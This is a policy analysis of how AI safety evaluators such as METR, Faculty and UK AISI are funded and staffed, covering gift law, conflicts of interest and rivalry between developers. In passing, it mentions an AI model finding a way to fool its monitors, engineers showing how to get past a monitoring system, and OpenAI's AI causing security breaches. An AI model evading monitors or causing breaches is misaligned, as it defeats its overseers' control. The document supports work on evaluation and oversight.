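UK AISI also manages money from developers through its Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The fund began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners including OpenAI and Microsoft later brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million, or about a fifth.

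Some of the support came as computing. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that channelled up to $1 million from Canada's AI safety institute to Canadian researchers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic also contributed computing. Cloud credits are less restrictive than credits for one company's products because researchers can use them to run many developers' models, or their own.

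More than 800 applicants competed in the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their proposals. After expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, it funded 60. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection and only increases the number of good projects the fund can afford.

The first round had looser rules. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. OpenAI had not yet joined when it was written, but Anthropic was already a funder. A developer could have marked down research that threatened its interests, though there is no sign that any company used this to steer a grant. A later fund could bar companies from scoring, or publish the scores they give.

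The project's advisers, who guide its research focus, include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero received one of the grants. Neither fact shows favouritism. In a field this small, a panel without such ties would lack some of the best-qualified people, so a fund needs a rule about who must recuse themselves when the panel discusses a proposal.

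The Alignment Project has been a useful source of research money for small safety bodies but a poor source of steady income. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on its milestones, so a body without savings may struggle to pay salaries while it waits. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI recommended that projects last six to 24 months. It promised another round for the summer of 2026, but later announced in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

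### What American law allows

A US federal agency can keep a gift only if a statute allows it. Without such a statute, an official who receives money for the government "from any source" must deposit it in the Treasury (31 U.S.C. 3302). This rule keeps agencies from using outside gifts to spend more than Congress has allowed.

15 U.S.C. 1522 allows the Commerce Department, which includes NIST and CAISI, to accept gifts of property "for the purpose of aiding or facilitating the work of the Department of Commerce". The statute does not mention services, so the department's lawyers would have to decide whether computing credits, which entitle the holder to a service, count as property.

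A cooperative research and development agreement avoids that question. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can carry out specified research with a company, which may contribute "funds, personnel, services, facilities, equipment, intellectual property, or other resources". The laboratory may contribute any of these except funds. It can also keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, which would reassure a developer but delay public disclosure. The agreement has to concern research, so it would not cover an investigation into whether the company broke the law.

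The rules on paying staff are stricter. 18 U.S.C. 209 makes it a crime for federal employees to receive "any salary, or any contribution to or supplementation of salary" from a private source for their government work, and for a company to pay it. The ban does not apply to people the government does not pay, or to "special government employees", temporary staff who serve no more than 130 days in a year.

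Under 31 U.S.C. 1342, federal officials "may not accept voluntary services" except in emergencies that threaten life or property. The government's lawyers and auditors have long accepted an exception for people who agree in writing beforehand to work without pay, unless a statute fixes the salary for the post. Federal employees, paid or unpaid, must also comply with 18 U.S.C. 208, which bars them from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or those of an outside employer.

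The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from states, universities and some non-profits for up to two years, with a possible extension. It does not cover commercial companies, so a developer cannot lend an engineer to an agency under the Act.

The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act, first introduced in Congress in 2024, would create a non-profit foundation to raise private donations for NIST's work. The National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration already have similar foundations. One for NIST would work much like a pooled fund, and would have the same weakness if most of its money came from developers. The bill's sponsors could reduce that risk by denying donors any say over projects and capping each donor's share.

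### British and European rules

UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, so a gift to it is a gift to the department, which has to account to the Treasury and Parliament for what it accepts. The Civil Service Code also forbids individual officials to accept benefits that "might reasonably be seen to compromise your personal judgement or integrity".

Britain is more open than the United States to borrowing staff from companies. The law normally requires open competition for civil service jobs, but the Civil Service Commission allows an exception for temporary secondments, in which a person works for the government while remaining employed elsewhere. A British institute could therefore host a developer's engineer without the criminal risk that American law creates. It would still have to keep the engineer away from the developer's models and any decisions that could affect the developer's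 rivals.

A British regulator needs Parliament's approval to charge companies, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 outlawed raising money for the Crown "without grant of Parliament". Parliament has given several regulators that approval. Financial firms pay for the Financial Conduct Authority, and the Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest online platforms to pay fees to Ofcom, the communications regulator. UK AISI has no power to require such fees.

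EU rules tightly restrict gifts from developers to the AI Office. The EU's Staff Regulations require officials to get permission before accepting "any honour, decoration, favour, gift or payment of any kind whatever" from outsiders. The EU's financial rules let its institutions accept donations and, in exceptional cases, sponsorship in kind, but sponsorship must not create a conflict of interest. That condition would be hard to meet for credits from a company that the AI Office may fine. The Commission draws its seconded experts mainly from national administrations, and its few exceptions do not cover commercial companies. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has no equivalent of the supervisory fee that large platforms pay, so a levy on AI developers would need new legislation.

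### One offer, taken item by item

Suppose a developer offers an American federal agency $2 million in credits for its own models and two engineers for a year. The engineers may be worth more than the credits. At the $100,000 a month that Hale reports for one Anthropic employee, they would cost about $2.4 million, making the whole offer worth $4.4 million. Associated Press puts the US centre's entire budget at $10 million a year, so an agency would be tempted to accept such an offer and would miss the support if it ended.

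The answer depends on whether the recipient is a regulator without a gift statute or a NIST laboratory:

| Offer | Regulator without a gift statute | NIST laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million in credits | Must refuse | Can accept for joint research, or perhaps as a gift |
| Engineers on the agency's payroll, with extra pay from the developer | A crime for both the engineers and the developer | The same |
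| Engineers whom the developer pays and the agency does not | Only if the agency may appoint unpaid staff, and not on matters that affect the developer | The same |
| Engineers who stay in the developer's employment and join a research project | No general route | Allowed under a cooperative research agreement |
| Engineers who resign and take only the agency's pay | Allowed, but they must sell their stock or keep out of matters that affect it | The same |

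The arrangement in the third row gives a regulator little, though it looks generous. The regulator would want the engineers mainly for their knowledge of the developer's systems, which they could not work on. They might also be barred from work on a rival's model, because a harsh finding could benefit their employer. The arrangement in the fourth row works well for building testing software, but the laboratory should not let the engineers judge any company's model. Boeing's representatives did both jobs, and the regulator often failed to learn what they knew.

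Resigning from a developer removes the legal problem, but political objections can remain. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic stock to lead CAISI. The administration pushed him out after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government. Britain has hired from developers more easily. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

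The regulator could decline the offer and suggest a different one. The developer could give the credits to NIST, which would use them to build tests that anyone can run. It could keep the engineers on its own staff and have them explain its systems to the regulator at scheduled, recorded meetings. The regulator would then know that the engineers spoke for the developer, and would have to check what they said. It could also sue the developer later without losing anything essential.

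### Public money and shared staff

Governments could easily afford to buy the same help. The UK institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American centre's, and $4.4 million is just over 5% of that. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the centre more money. A regulator that buys credits can choose among developers. It can also keep its tests private from the developer it is examining, at least if it can run the model on hardware that the developer does not control.

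Publicly funded institutes cannot easily match developers' pay, and they are exposed to politics. The US centre still lacks permanent legal standing. A statute could provide it, set a fixed term for the centre's director and require the centre to publish, which would probably protect its independence more than a larger budget would. A levy could make an institute's income steadier, but it would not stop a government from replacing the director or changing the rules on publication.

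Public institutes can also help one another. Ten, including those of Kenya, Singapore and the EU, belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's meeting in Seoul, where it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full capabilities. UK AISI also presented a newly released manual on the engineering side of its work. A new institute can use such material without any obligation to a developer.

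The French institute contributed advice for bodies with limited time, computing and staff. It recommends first deciding who will use a result and how it would change what they do, then starting with a light test and testing in more depth only if something turns up. A small regulator that works this way may need much less than $2 million in credits.

Sharing staff is harder than sharing manuals, but the law makes it easier than borrowing staff from companies. An American state could borrow a NIST engineer under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the Commission's secondment rules favour experts from national institutes. But a developer may tell a testing institute less if the institute's staff might later help to prosecute it. California would do better to borrow someone who had never worked on OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, or to look for its expert at a university.

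## Checking whether the small body is independent

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some ways but not others. A university expert who has never worked on OpenAI's models may still own the company's stock, hope for a job there or depend on a donor who has invested in it. METR takes no money from developers but needs their permission to study unreleased models. A small body, or anyone relying on its work, should therefore check each kind of independence separately.

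| Property | Question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Could the body keep its staff for a year if this developer withdrew all its money and free services? | Accounts listing each developer's payments and credits, the size of the reserves, and the payment terms |
| Operational | Who chose the subject, the systems, the timing and the team? | A test plan dated before the work began, with a log of later changes and refused requests |
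| Editorial | Can the developer change or block a conclusion it dislikes? | The publication clause, and a note of how much each redaction matters |
| Personal | Would anyone on the team, or their close family, gain or lose from the result? | Signed declarations of stock, past jobs, job talks and family ties, and a record of who stepped aside |
| Donors | Do the body's main donors own part of the developer or of a rival? | A list of large donors and their investments in AI companies |

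### Applying the tests

The share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer is a useful figure, but it leaves out free computing and savings. Suppose an evaluator receives $500,000 a year from a developer and has $600,000 in reserve. If the developer withdrew, the reserve would replace that money for a little over 14 months. If the developer had also been supplying $300,000 a year in computing credits that the evaluator would now have to buy, the reserve would last only nine months. An evaluator with no reserve would have to cut its work almost at once.

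The party that pays for a review need not be the one that chooses the reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues explain that the firm always pays, but either the firm or the regulator may appoint the reviewer. A reviewer appointed by the regulator has less reason to please the firm, even though the firm still pays.

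Operational independence can be weak even when a developer never interferes with a test. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that decides when reviews happen may invite evaluators mainly when it expects good results. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need before testing starts. Evaluators should document and justify any changes, and report the planned tests separately from later exploration. If the developer withholds necessary evidence, the evaluator should be able to conclude that it cannot reach a judgement, because otherwise a developer could get a better result by sharing less.

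An evaluator's editorial independence can vary from one project to the next. METR published its 2026 risk report on four developers without needing their approval. When it investigated the Hugging Face incident the same year, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the project's scope and terms. Readers deciding how far to trust a report should therefore check the terms of that project, regardless of the evaluator's general reputation.

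A former employee of a developer may go easy on old friends or hold a grudge. Stock is easier to measure than personal ties. Someone who still held OpenAI's average stock award for 2025, about $1.5 million, would lose $15,000 if the company's value fell by 1%. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to impress the people they are evaluating, but that hope leaves no financial record, so a form that covers only current investments will miss it.

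Donors matter most to a small body's independence when they own part of the developer or support many evaluators. In the first case, a damaging report could cost the donor money. In the second, the donor's views about which risks are serious could shape much of the field, even if no one discusses a particular report.

Shared beliefs are harder to check than any of these. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, who find "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups often know the same people and think about AI risk in similar ways, so they may overlook the same things. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have opinions, but want them to state their value judgements openly and link each finding to its evidence, so that someone with different opinions can check it.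 They admit that disclosure and recusal (stepping aside) work for financial conflicts, while political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

### What the rules demand

Most current rules on evaluators' independence limit developers' payments without banning them, and several leave the limit vague.

| Rule | Developer payment | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators | Limited: nothing that depends on the result, and no significant commercial ties | Voluntary |
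| EU code of practice | No outright ban, but external evaluators must be "independent" | Now, for developers that signed the code's safety chapter |
| EU AI Act, experts appointed by the Commission | In effect barred, because experts must be independent of every AI provider | When the Commission has experts evaluate a model for it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Limited: auditors must be "financially independent" | Annual audits from 2028 |
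| California SB 813 | No ban reported; applicants must demonstrate independence | When an organisation seeks state approval, by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No ban reported; auditors must register | By 2029 |

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member holds direct equity in it (Kalkar and colleagues). The clause applies to individuals, so an organisation can still take the job and assign it to someone else. It also seems to permit indirect holdings, such as a stake in a venture fund that has invested in the company.

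The Forum has since set out conditions for evaluators who work inside developers. Charnock and colleagues draw on these conditions to say that evaluators should at least keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid both significant commercial ties and rewards that depend on the result. A small flat fee seems acceptable, but without a figure for what counts as "significant", an evaluator and its critics can disagree in good faith about whether a tie qualifies.

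The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers evaluators chosen by developers. Its signatories promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test models that could pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect a whole market or society. The most natural reading is that an evaluator must not depend on the developer financially but may accept a fee. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. It can also do so if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

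The AI Act is stricter about experts the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model. They need relevant expertise, the ability to work objectively, and "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". A consultant to Google would therefore be a poor candidate to assess OpenAI for the Commission, although the code might allow OpenAI to choose the same person. The stricter test makes sense for the Commission because it may use the evaluation to decide whether to fine a company, and it has to treat competing companies fairly.

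Illinois requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit whether they comply with the state's rules. The auditor must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Since the developer hires and normally pays the auditor, the phrase cannot sensibly bar all payment, but it could rule out an auditor that owns the developer's stock or gets most of its income from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that approves auditors under the law, so a developer will presumably be the first to judge whether its own auditor qualifies.

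American financial auditing has more precise rules, which Illinois could copy. The Securities and Exchange Commission defines and bans the financial, employment and business relationships that compromise an auditor's independence. A separate rule requires disclosure. Before accepting a client and every year afterwards, an audit firm must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably be thought to affect its independence, discuss the possible effects and confirm that it is independent.

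Under California's SB 813, an organisation that wants official approval must convince the state's Government Operations Agency that it has "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Being listed can help a small body show its credentials, but it is weaker evidence of independence than passing a test. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a bill in Ohio that would let the state withdraw an evaluator's licence if it lost its independence from the AI industry. This addresses cases that a one-off approval would miss, such as an evaluator signing a large contract with a developer the month after the state approved it.

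All of these rules concern the evaluator's own ties to developers. Most of them would probably not cover a foundation that supports the evaluator and whose founder owns part of a developer.

### Who funds the evaluations that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, helps show how common shared donors are. Its researchers identified who carried out each evaluation in 75 public system cards, then linked the evaluators to their funders using disclosures from either party.

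Of the 519 evaluations in the study, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of the evaluators that help them. Much of the remaining money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders that repeatedly support evaluators.

Some repetition would occur by chance, so the researchers compared the real concentration of funding with what chance alone would produce. For example, if 20 grants were distributed at random among ten funders, each would make two on average, but at least one would usually make four or more. A count of repeat funders could therefore make an ordinary pattern look suspicious. The researchers found that the real funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

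That result does not show that funders influenced any findings. Foundations may support the same evaluators because there are few good ones, or because one foundation relies on another's research. But concentration creates a risk for the evaluators. If three share a main donor and that donor changes its priorities, all three could lose money in the same year and be less able to help one another.

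The study can only count what evaluators and funders disclose. An undisclosed payment from a developer would make an evaluator look more independent than it is. Pooled funds also hide information, though less suspiciously, because a reader may see the fund's name but not its donors. This missing data could make funding look less concentrated than it is, if several funds share the same wealthy donor, or more concentrated, if one fund represents hundreds of unconnected people.

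Developers also write the system cards themselves, so the cards would leave out any evaluation that a developer commissioned but did not cite, and most criticism from people it never invited. A count gives a quick benchmark the same weight as a review lasting several months. The 68% therefore describes what developers choose to publish, not the share of all safety work that lacks outside scrutiny.

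A small body can make this kind of research easier by publicly naming every donor that provides more than, say, 5% of its income and disclosing any credits from developers. It could ask the managers of pooled funds for the same information about their largest contributors. Donors who want to remain anonymous could give smaller amounts.

### METR's donors and personal ties

METR refuses developers' money, so it does well on most of the financial test, but it does rely on free model access and computing. The remaining doubts are mostly about its donors and its staff's social and professional ties, particularly to Anthropic.

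Some of the people behind METR's funding may gain if Anthropic becomes more valuable. Anthropic named Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as an investor when it announced its first large funding round in 2021. Schmidt also co-founded Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's donors. Anthropic listed Jane Street as an investor in its September 2025 round, and individuals from Jane Street have donated to METR.

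These links are weaker than a payment from Anthropic. A foundation's grants are separate from its founder's investments, and any one Jane Street employee's interest in Anthropic may be tiny. METR also has many other donors, so it could afford to lose either of these donors. The links do not show that anyone has tried to influence a report. But METR's policy on gifts would not cover them, because it applies to donors who work for a developer, not to donors who have invested in one. METR could fill the gap by asking its largest donors to declare their holdings in AI companies.

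The influence of personal ties is harder to judge. Sharing a building with employees of AI companies, as METR does, can help evaluators learn what is happening in the field, but it can also make a harsh report more awkward to write. METR has disclosed the arrangement, but readers cannot tell from this whether a friendship changed a conclusion.

METR could test whether it favours Anthropic. It often examines several developers on the same subject, so it could ask reviewers from outside its usual circle to grade the evidence with the companies' names removed. If they judged Anthropic more severely than METR had, but agreed with METR about the other companies, that would be a warning sign of bias. The method would not work for every project, because an expert might recognise a company from its technical systems. But it would provide evidence about bias that a declaration of interests cannot.

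METR's new team at Anthropic makes the problem more pressing. Its members will work alongside Anthropic's staff for a long time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that such closeness can weaken independence. They suggest that colleagues who are not embedded periodically review the team's findings, but under the agreement with Anthropic, the rest of METR cannot see the team's confidential work. Anthropic and METR could approve one or two senior METR reviewers who work elsewhere and visit only to check the team's reasoning. This would slightly increase the risk of a leak, but it would let people who don't work with Anthropic's engineers every day check the team's conclusions.

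### Accenture's commercial partnership

Anthropic announced its evaluation work with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators. Anthropic is paying for the first phase of the work, which involves Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture agreed to buy earlier that year.

Accenture and Anthropic had already announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, Anthropic's model, and help its clients adopt it. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, therefore earns money by persuading other companies to use the product that Faculty is helping to evaluate. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, Accenture could find it harder to persuade them.

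Accenture would pass a test based on the share of its income that comes from Anthropic. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even a $70 million evaluation contract would be only 0.1% of that, while losing a contract of that size might force a small non-profit to close. Large consultancies can also provide more staff and better security than most evaluators, which is an advantage when METR has only six people inside Anthropic.

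The partnership is a bigger problem than the fee. An evaluator applying the Forum's conditions could reasonably object that a joint business involving 30,000 employees is a significant commercial tie. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They compare this to American law, which since 2002 has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. But much of the Accenture partnership consists of Accenture selling services based on Claude to its own clients, and a rule that covered only services sold to the developer could miss this. Independence rules should also cover money the evaluator makes from the success of the developer's products.

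Anthropic would prefer a government or a dedicated fund to pay evaluators in the long run. That would answer only part of the objection, because Accenture would still have an interest in selling Claude. Accenture could reduce the conflict by keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from its sales staff and by not tying the evaluators' pay or promotion to the Claude business. Having another organisation repeat the most important tests would also help. Even so, Accenture is better suited to finding faults for Anthropic to fix than to reassuring the public that Claude is safe.

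METR and Accenture have nearly opposite weaknesses. METR has no fee or joint business to protect, but it belongs to the same small social world as the developers and depends on their goodwill for access. Accenture can survive without Anthropic's fee and has thousands of staff with no ties to that world, but it profits when Claude sells. A rule that covered only payments from developers would catch Accenture's fee but miss the most important remaining concern about each organization.

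### The cost of strict exclusion

A small body that excluded everyone with a tie to a developer might have nobody left to do the work. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators developers hire. Charnock and colleagues consider a blanket ban on people with past connections to developers impractical and undesirable. Former employees may know where to look for problems that an outsider would miss.

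The number of experts excluded by a ban on past industry jobs depends on which companies the ban covers. Imagine 30 specialists who could judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, of whom 12 have worked for a frontier developer, including four who have worked for the company under examination. A ban covering every frontier developer would leave 18 people, while a ban covering only the company under examination would leave 26. But eight of those 26 have worked for its competitors and may have their own reasons to be harsh.

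An overly strict rule can also reduce scrutiny. Under the EU code, a developer that searches early for a qualified independent evaluator and finds none can go ahead without one. If the definition of independence were so narrow that almost nobody met it, developers could use that exception more often. Their own employees would then do the whole evaluation, and employees have stronger ties to the developer than the people the rule excluded.

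It makes sense to be strictest about ties that a person can end, such as owning stock in the developer, accepting a bonus that depends on the result or discussing a job there. If someone refuses to end them, another person can do the work. The field would lose few experts by banning these ties, although people may need time to sell stock in a private company. Nobody can undo a past job or a sibling's career, so for these ties a small body can set a waiting period, limit what the person works on and tell readers about the connection.

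Under American law, some senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for a bank they recently supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators could observe a similar gap before joining a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. This would make recruitment harder, because evaluators would have to delay moving to much better-paid jobs. A small body could pay people during the gap, but a full year at METR's highest advertised salary would cost about $503,000 per person. A shorter gap, or one limited to senior staff, might be more realistic.

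Evaluators could also rotate between developers, preferably a few at a time. If a team of six replaced two members every six months, four people with some experience would remain at each change, and the whole team would be new after 18 months. This would require a larger staff than most small bodies have, so they may have to start by rotating only the team leader.

Another solution is to divide the work according to people's ties to the developer. A former OpenAI engineer could explain how a monitoring system works and suggest ways to get past it, while someone with no connection to OpenAI decides what the results mean. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has long used a similar division. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, but separate committees oversee the research and review the results.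 The committees are independent of the sponsors and of each other.

A small evaluator can do all of this without a large compliance department. Kalkar and colleagues think it could use detailed written procedures and conflict-of-interest declarations to show that it is well run. Staff could update their declarations before each project, and someone outside the project team, such as a board member, could decide who has to step aside. If the evaluator publishes that decision with its report, a critic can object to a particular tie instead of guessing what the evaluator left out.

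## How rivalry between developers limits partnerships

Competition between developers causes problems even for an evaluator with careful conflict-of-interest rules. Each developer would like its rivals to pay for outside testing, fears that an evaluator will leak its secrets to a competitor, and may want to hire the evaluator's best people. Competition law also limits what developers can agree among themselves about supporting evaluators.

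### Free-riding

Suppose five developers could pay for an evaluator whose work helps them all, perhaps by building tests that any of them can use or by preventing an accident that would damage the whole industry. Each dollar given brings every developer 40 cents of benefit, so the group gets $2 of benefit but the donor gets back only 40 cents. The table shows what happens if some of the five give $1 million each.

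| Developers that give | Net gain for each giver | Gain for each non-giver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | –$0.6 million | $0.4 million |
| 2 | –$0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 3 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 4 | $0.6 million | $1.6 million |
| 5 | $1.0 million | – |

If all five developers give the evaluator $1 million, each comes out $1 million ahead. If one drops out, it gains $1.6 million from the other four's contributions. Each developer is $600,000 better off keeping its million, whatever the others do. If all five reason this way, the evaluator gets nothing.

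Matching pledges can change the choice. If each of the other four developers promises to add $m$ dollars for every dollar that one developer gives, that developer's return on a dollar is

$$0.4(1 + 4m)$$

This exceeds $1 once $m$ is above 0.375, so the others need to match only about 38 cents each. Alternatively, developers could promise to pay only if enough others do. At least three must take part for those who pay to gain more than they give, but each developer would rather be one of the two that pay nothing. Requiring all five to join removes that temptation but lets any one developer block the fund.

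Anthropic expects that it would slow or pause development if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A similar conditional promise of money would be much easier to verify, because the fund could publish what it receives.

With a levy, every developer pays $1 million and gets $2 million of benefit, and none can save money by holding back. A developer that would never give alone could therefore support a law that makes everyone pay. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI supports the federal AI framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The framework's safety provisions, including compulsory independent review, are now in the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.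 Compulsory review would stop a company from skipping scrutiny while its rivals accept it. It differs from a levy because each company might still hire its own reviewer, as in Illinois.

A levy can also cost developers more than it brings them. If each dollar of the levy brought each of the five developers 15 cents, they would get back 75 cents in total. The public might still gain enough to justify the levy, but the developers would have good reason to oppose it.

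A developer would fund an evaluator alone if its own return were greater than its cost. Suppose each dollar given produces $2 of benefit across the industry, of which the donor receives 40 cents. A report that the donor can show to customers might be worth more than the remaining 60 cents of its cost. A very large developer might receive $1.10 of the $2 because it has the most to lose from an industry-wide scandal. If a dollar of credits costs a developer 30 cents to supply and helps the evaluator as much as a dollar of cash, the developer gains 10 cents.

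Free-riding may be one reason developers have been more willing to give model access than money for shared work. The small size of the AI Safety Fund is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the field also has few people who could spend more money well.

### Trade secrets

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could reveal a method by asking the other company's engineers a well-informed question. Even an evaluator who leaks nothing may come under suspicion if a rival releases something similar a few months later, and would struggle to prove their innocence.

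In the autumn's negotiations, according to The Indian Express, the parties discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The drawbacks would depend on whether the ban covered people or whole organisations. If it covered only people, METR could send a separate team to each company. If it covered organisations, METR would have had to leave Anthropic before starting at OpenAI, and no evaluator could compare two developers from the inside during the same months.

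Separate teams take up a large share of a small body's staff. The six METR employees at Anthropic, who cannot share their work with the rest of METR, make up more than a tenth of its staff. A team of that size at each of five developers would need 30 people, or over 60% of METR's staff. An evaluator with eight employees could not fill two teams of six.

Keeping evaluation teams separate may also let a known danger go unchecked. If METR's team at Anthropic found a new way for a model to fool its monitors, confidentiality could prevent METR's team at OpenAI from looking for the same weakness there. Developers could agree in advance to let an evaluator share a general description of a weakness, without code or details of the model, once the first company has had 30 days to fix it. Security researchers often handle flaws in ordinary software similarly.

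Another proposal from the negotiations was to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators. This needs fewer of the evaluator's own staff, but the watchers would learn what the evaluators suspected, and other employees might speak less openly in front of them. Computers that never leave the building and records of which files each evaluator opened would protect secrets with fewer side effects.

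Secrecy also makes it harder for a second evaluator to check the first one's work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the developers' own view, warns that perfect replication may be impossible when a test relies on a company's sensitive intellectual property.

### Influence over tests and rules

A developer that lends engineers to a regulator may shape the tests its rivals must pass. In *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 newsletter article, aicentral argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it.

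A developer that helps to write safety rules can disadvantage its rivals without meaning to, because its engineers will naturally suggest the safeguards they know. Suppose a company that runs its models only on its own servers helps to write a rule requiring developers to be able to cut off dangerous users. The company could comply easily, but a rival that publishes its models' weights, the numbers that anyone can download to run the model, could not. The rule might be good for safety, but the rival would have good reason to wonder why the regulator adopted it.

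Some smaller and open-source developers already fear that voluntary government testing frameworks will entrench closed models that appear to have the government's approval. That could happen even if the tests were fair. Under the framework that the White House finalised in August 2026, developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, although a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

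How much influence a developer has depends partly on how the small body divides its attention:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One developer paired with one body | The body learns that developer's systems thoroughly | Rivals may distrust its findings, and it has nowhere to turn if the partnership ends |
| Evaluators that rotate between developers | No developer keeps a friendly evaluator for long | Each evaluator has to learn a new company's systems |
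| One evaluator serving several developers | It can ask every company the same questions | It may repeat the same mistake everywhere, and it holds several companies' secrets |

If a rotating evaluator needs two months to understand a developer and moves on after six, it spends a third of its time learning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors design their studies differently, so results may also change from year to year because the evaluator has changed.

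METR's 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the best example of a shared arrangement. From mid-February to mid-March, METR examined the four companies' internal use of AI agents, instead of waiting for one of them to release a model. It wrote a private report for each company and asked each which non-public facts METR could disclose before writing the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve it. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

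Because four companies took part, no single company could shape the questions to suit itself. But METR had to make concessions to get them all to join. A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of participants whether a fifth company started and withdrew. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it could not firmly defend the claim and the claim mattered little to its conclusions.

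The missing comparisons are a real loss because they are the main thing a shared evaluator can offer that four separate ones cannot. Before the next round, METR could agree with the companies on a short list of facts to publish about each one, such as the share of agent activity that the company monitors. It could also name any company that withdraws after the round starts. Some companies might then refuse to join, so METR may have to introduce these terms gradually.

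Developers and the public also have to believe that the shared evaluator is neutral. According to Clubic, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, say that METR is not truly independent of Anthropic. A regulator faces the same suspicion when it accepts one company's help. It could publicly name whoever proposed each test and, before adopting the test, try it on models from several developers, including one that publishes its weights. If only the proposer's models passed, the regulator would have reason to check whether the test favored them.

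### Hiring evaluators or buying them

A developer impressed by an evaluator may offer the evaluator's staff jobs. This can be good for safety, because someone who has found the weak points in a company's monitoring is well placed to fix them. But if Anthropic hired METR's embedded team, METR would lose both the team and most of what it knew about Anthropic's systems.

A developer can also try to buy the whole organisation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had looked into buying Goodfire, the interpretability company now working inside OpenAI. OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had spoken to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches.

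ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of the report, adds that a senior OpenAI manager proposed either a purchase or some other commercial deal. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks. No purchase followed, and Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

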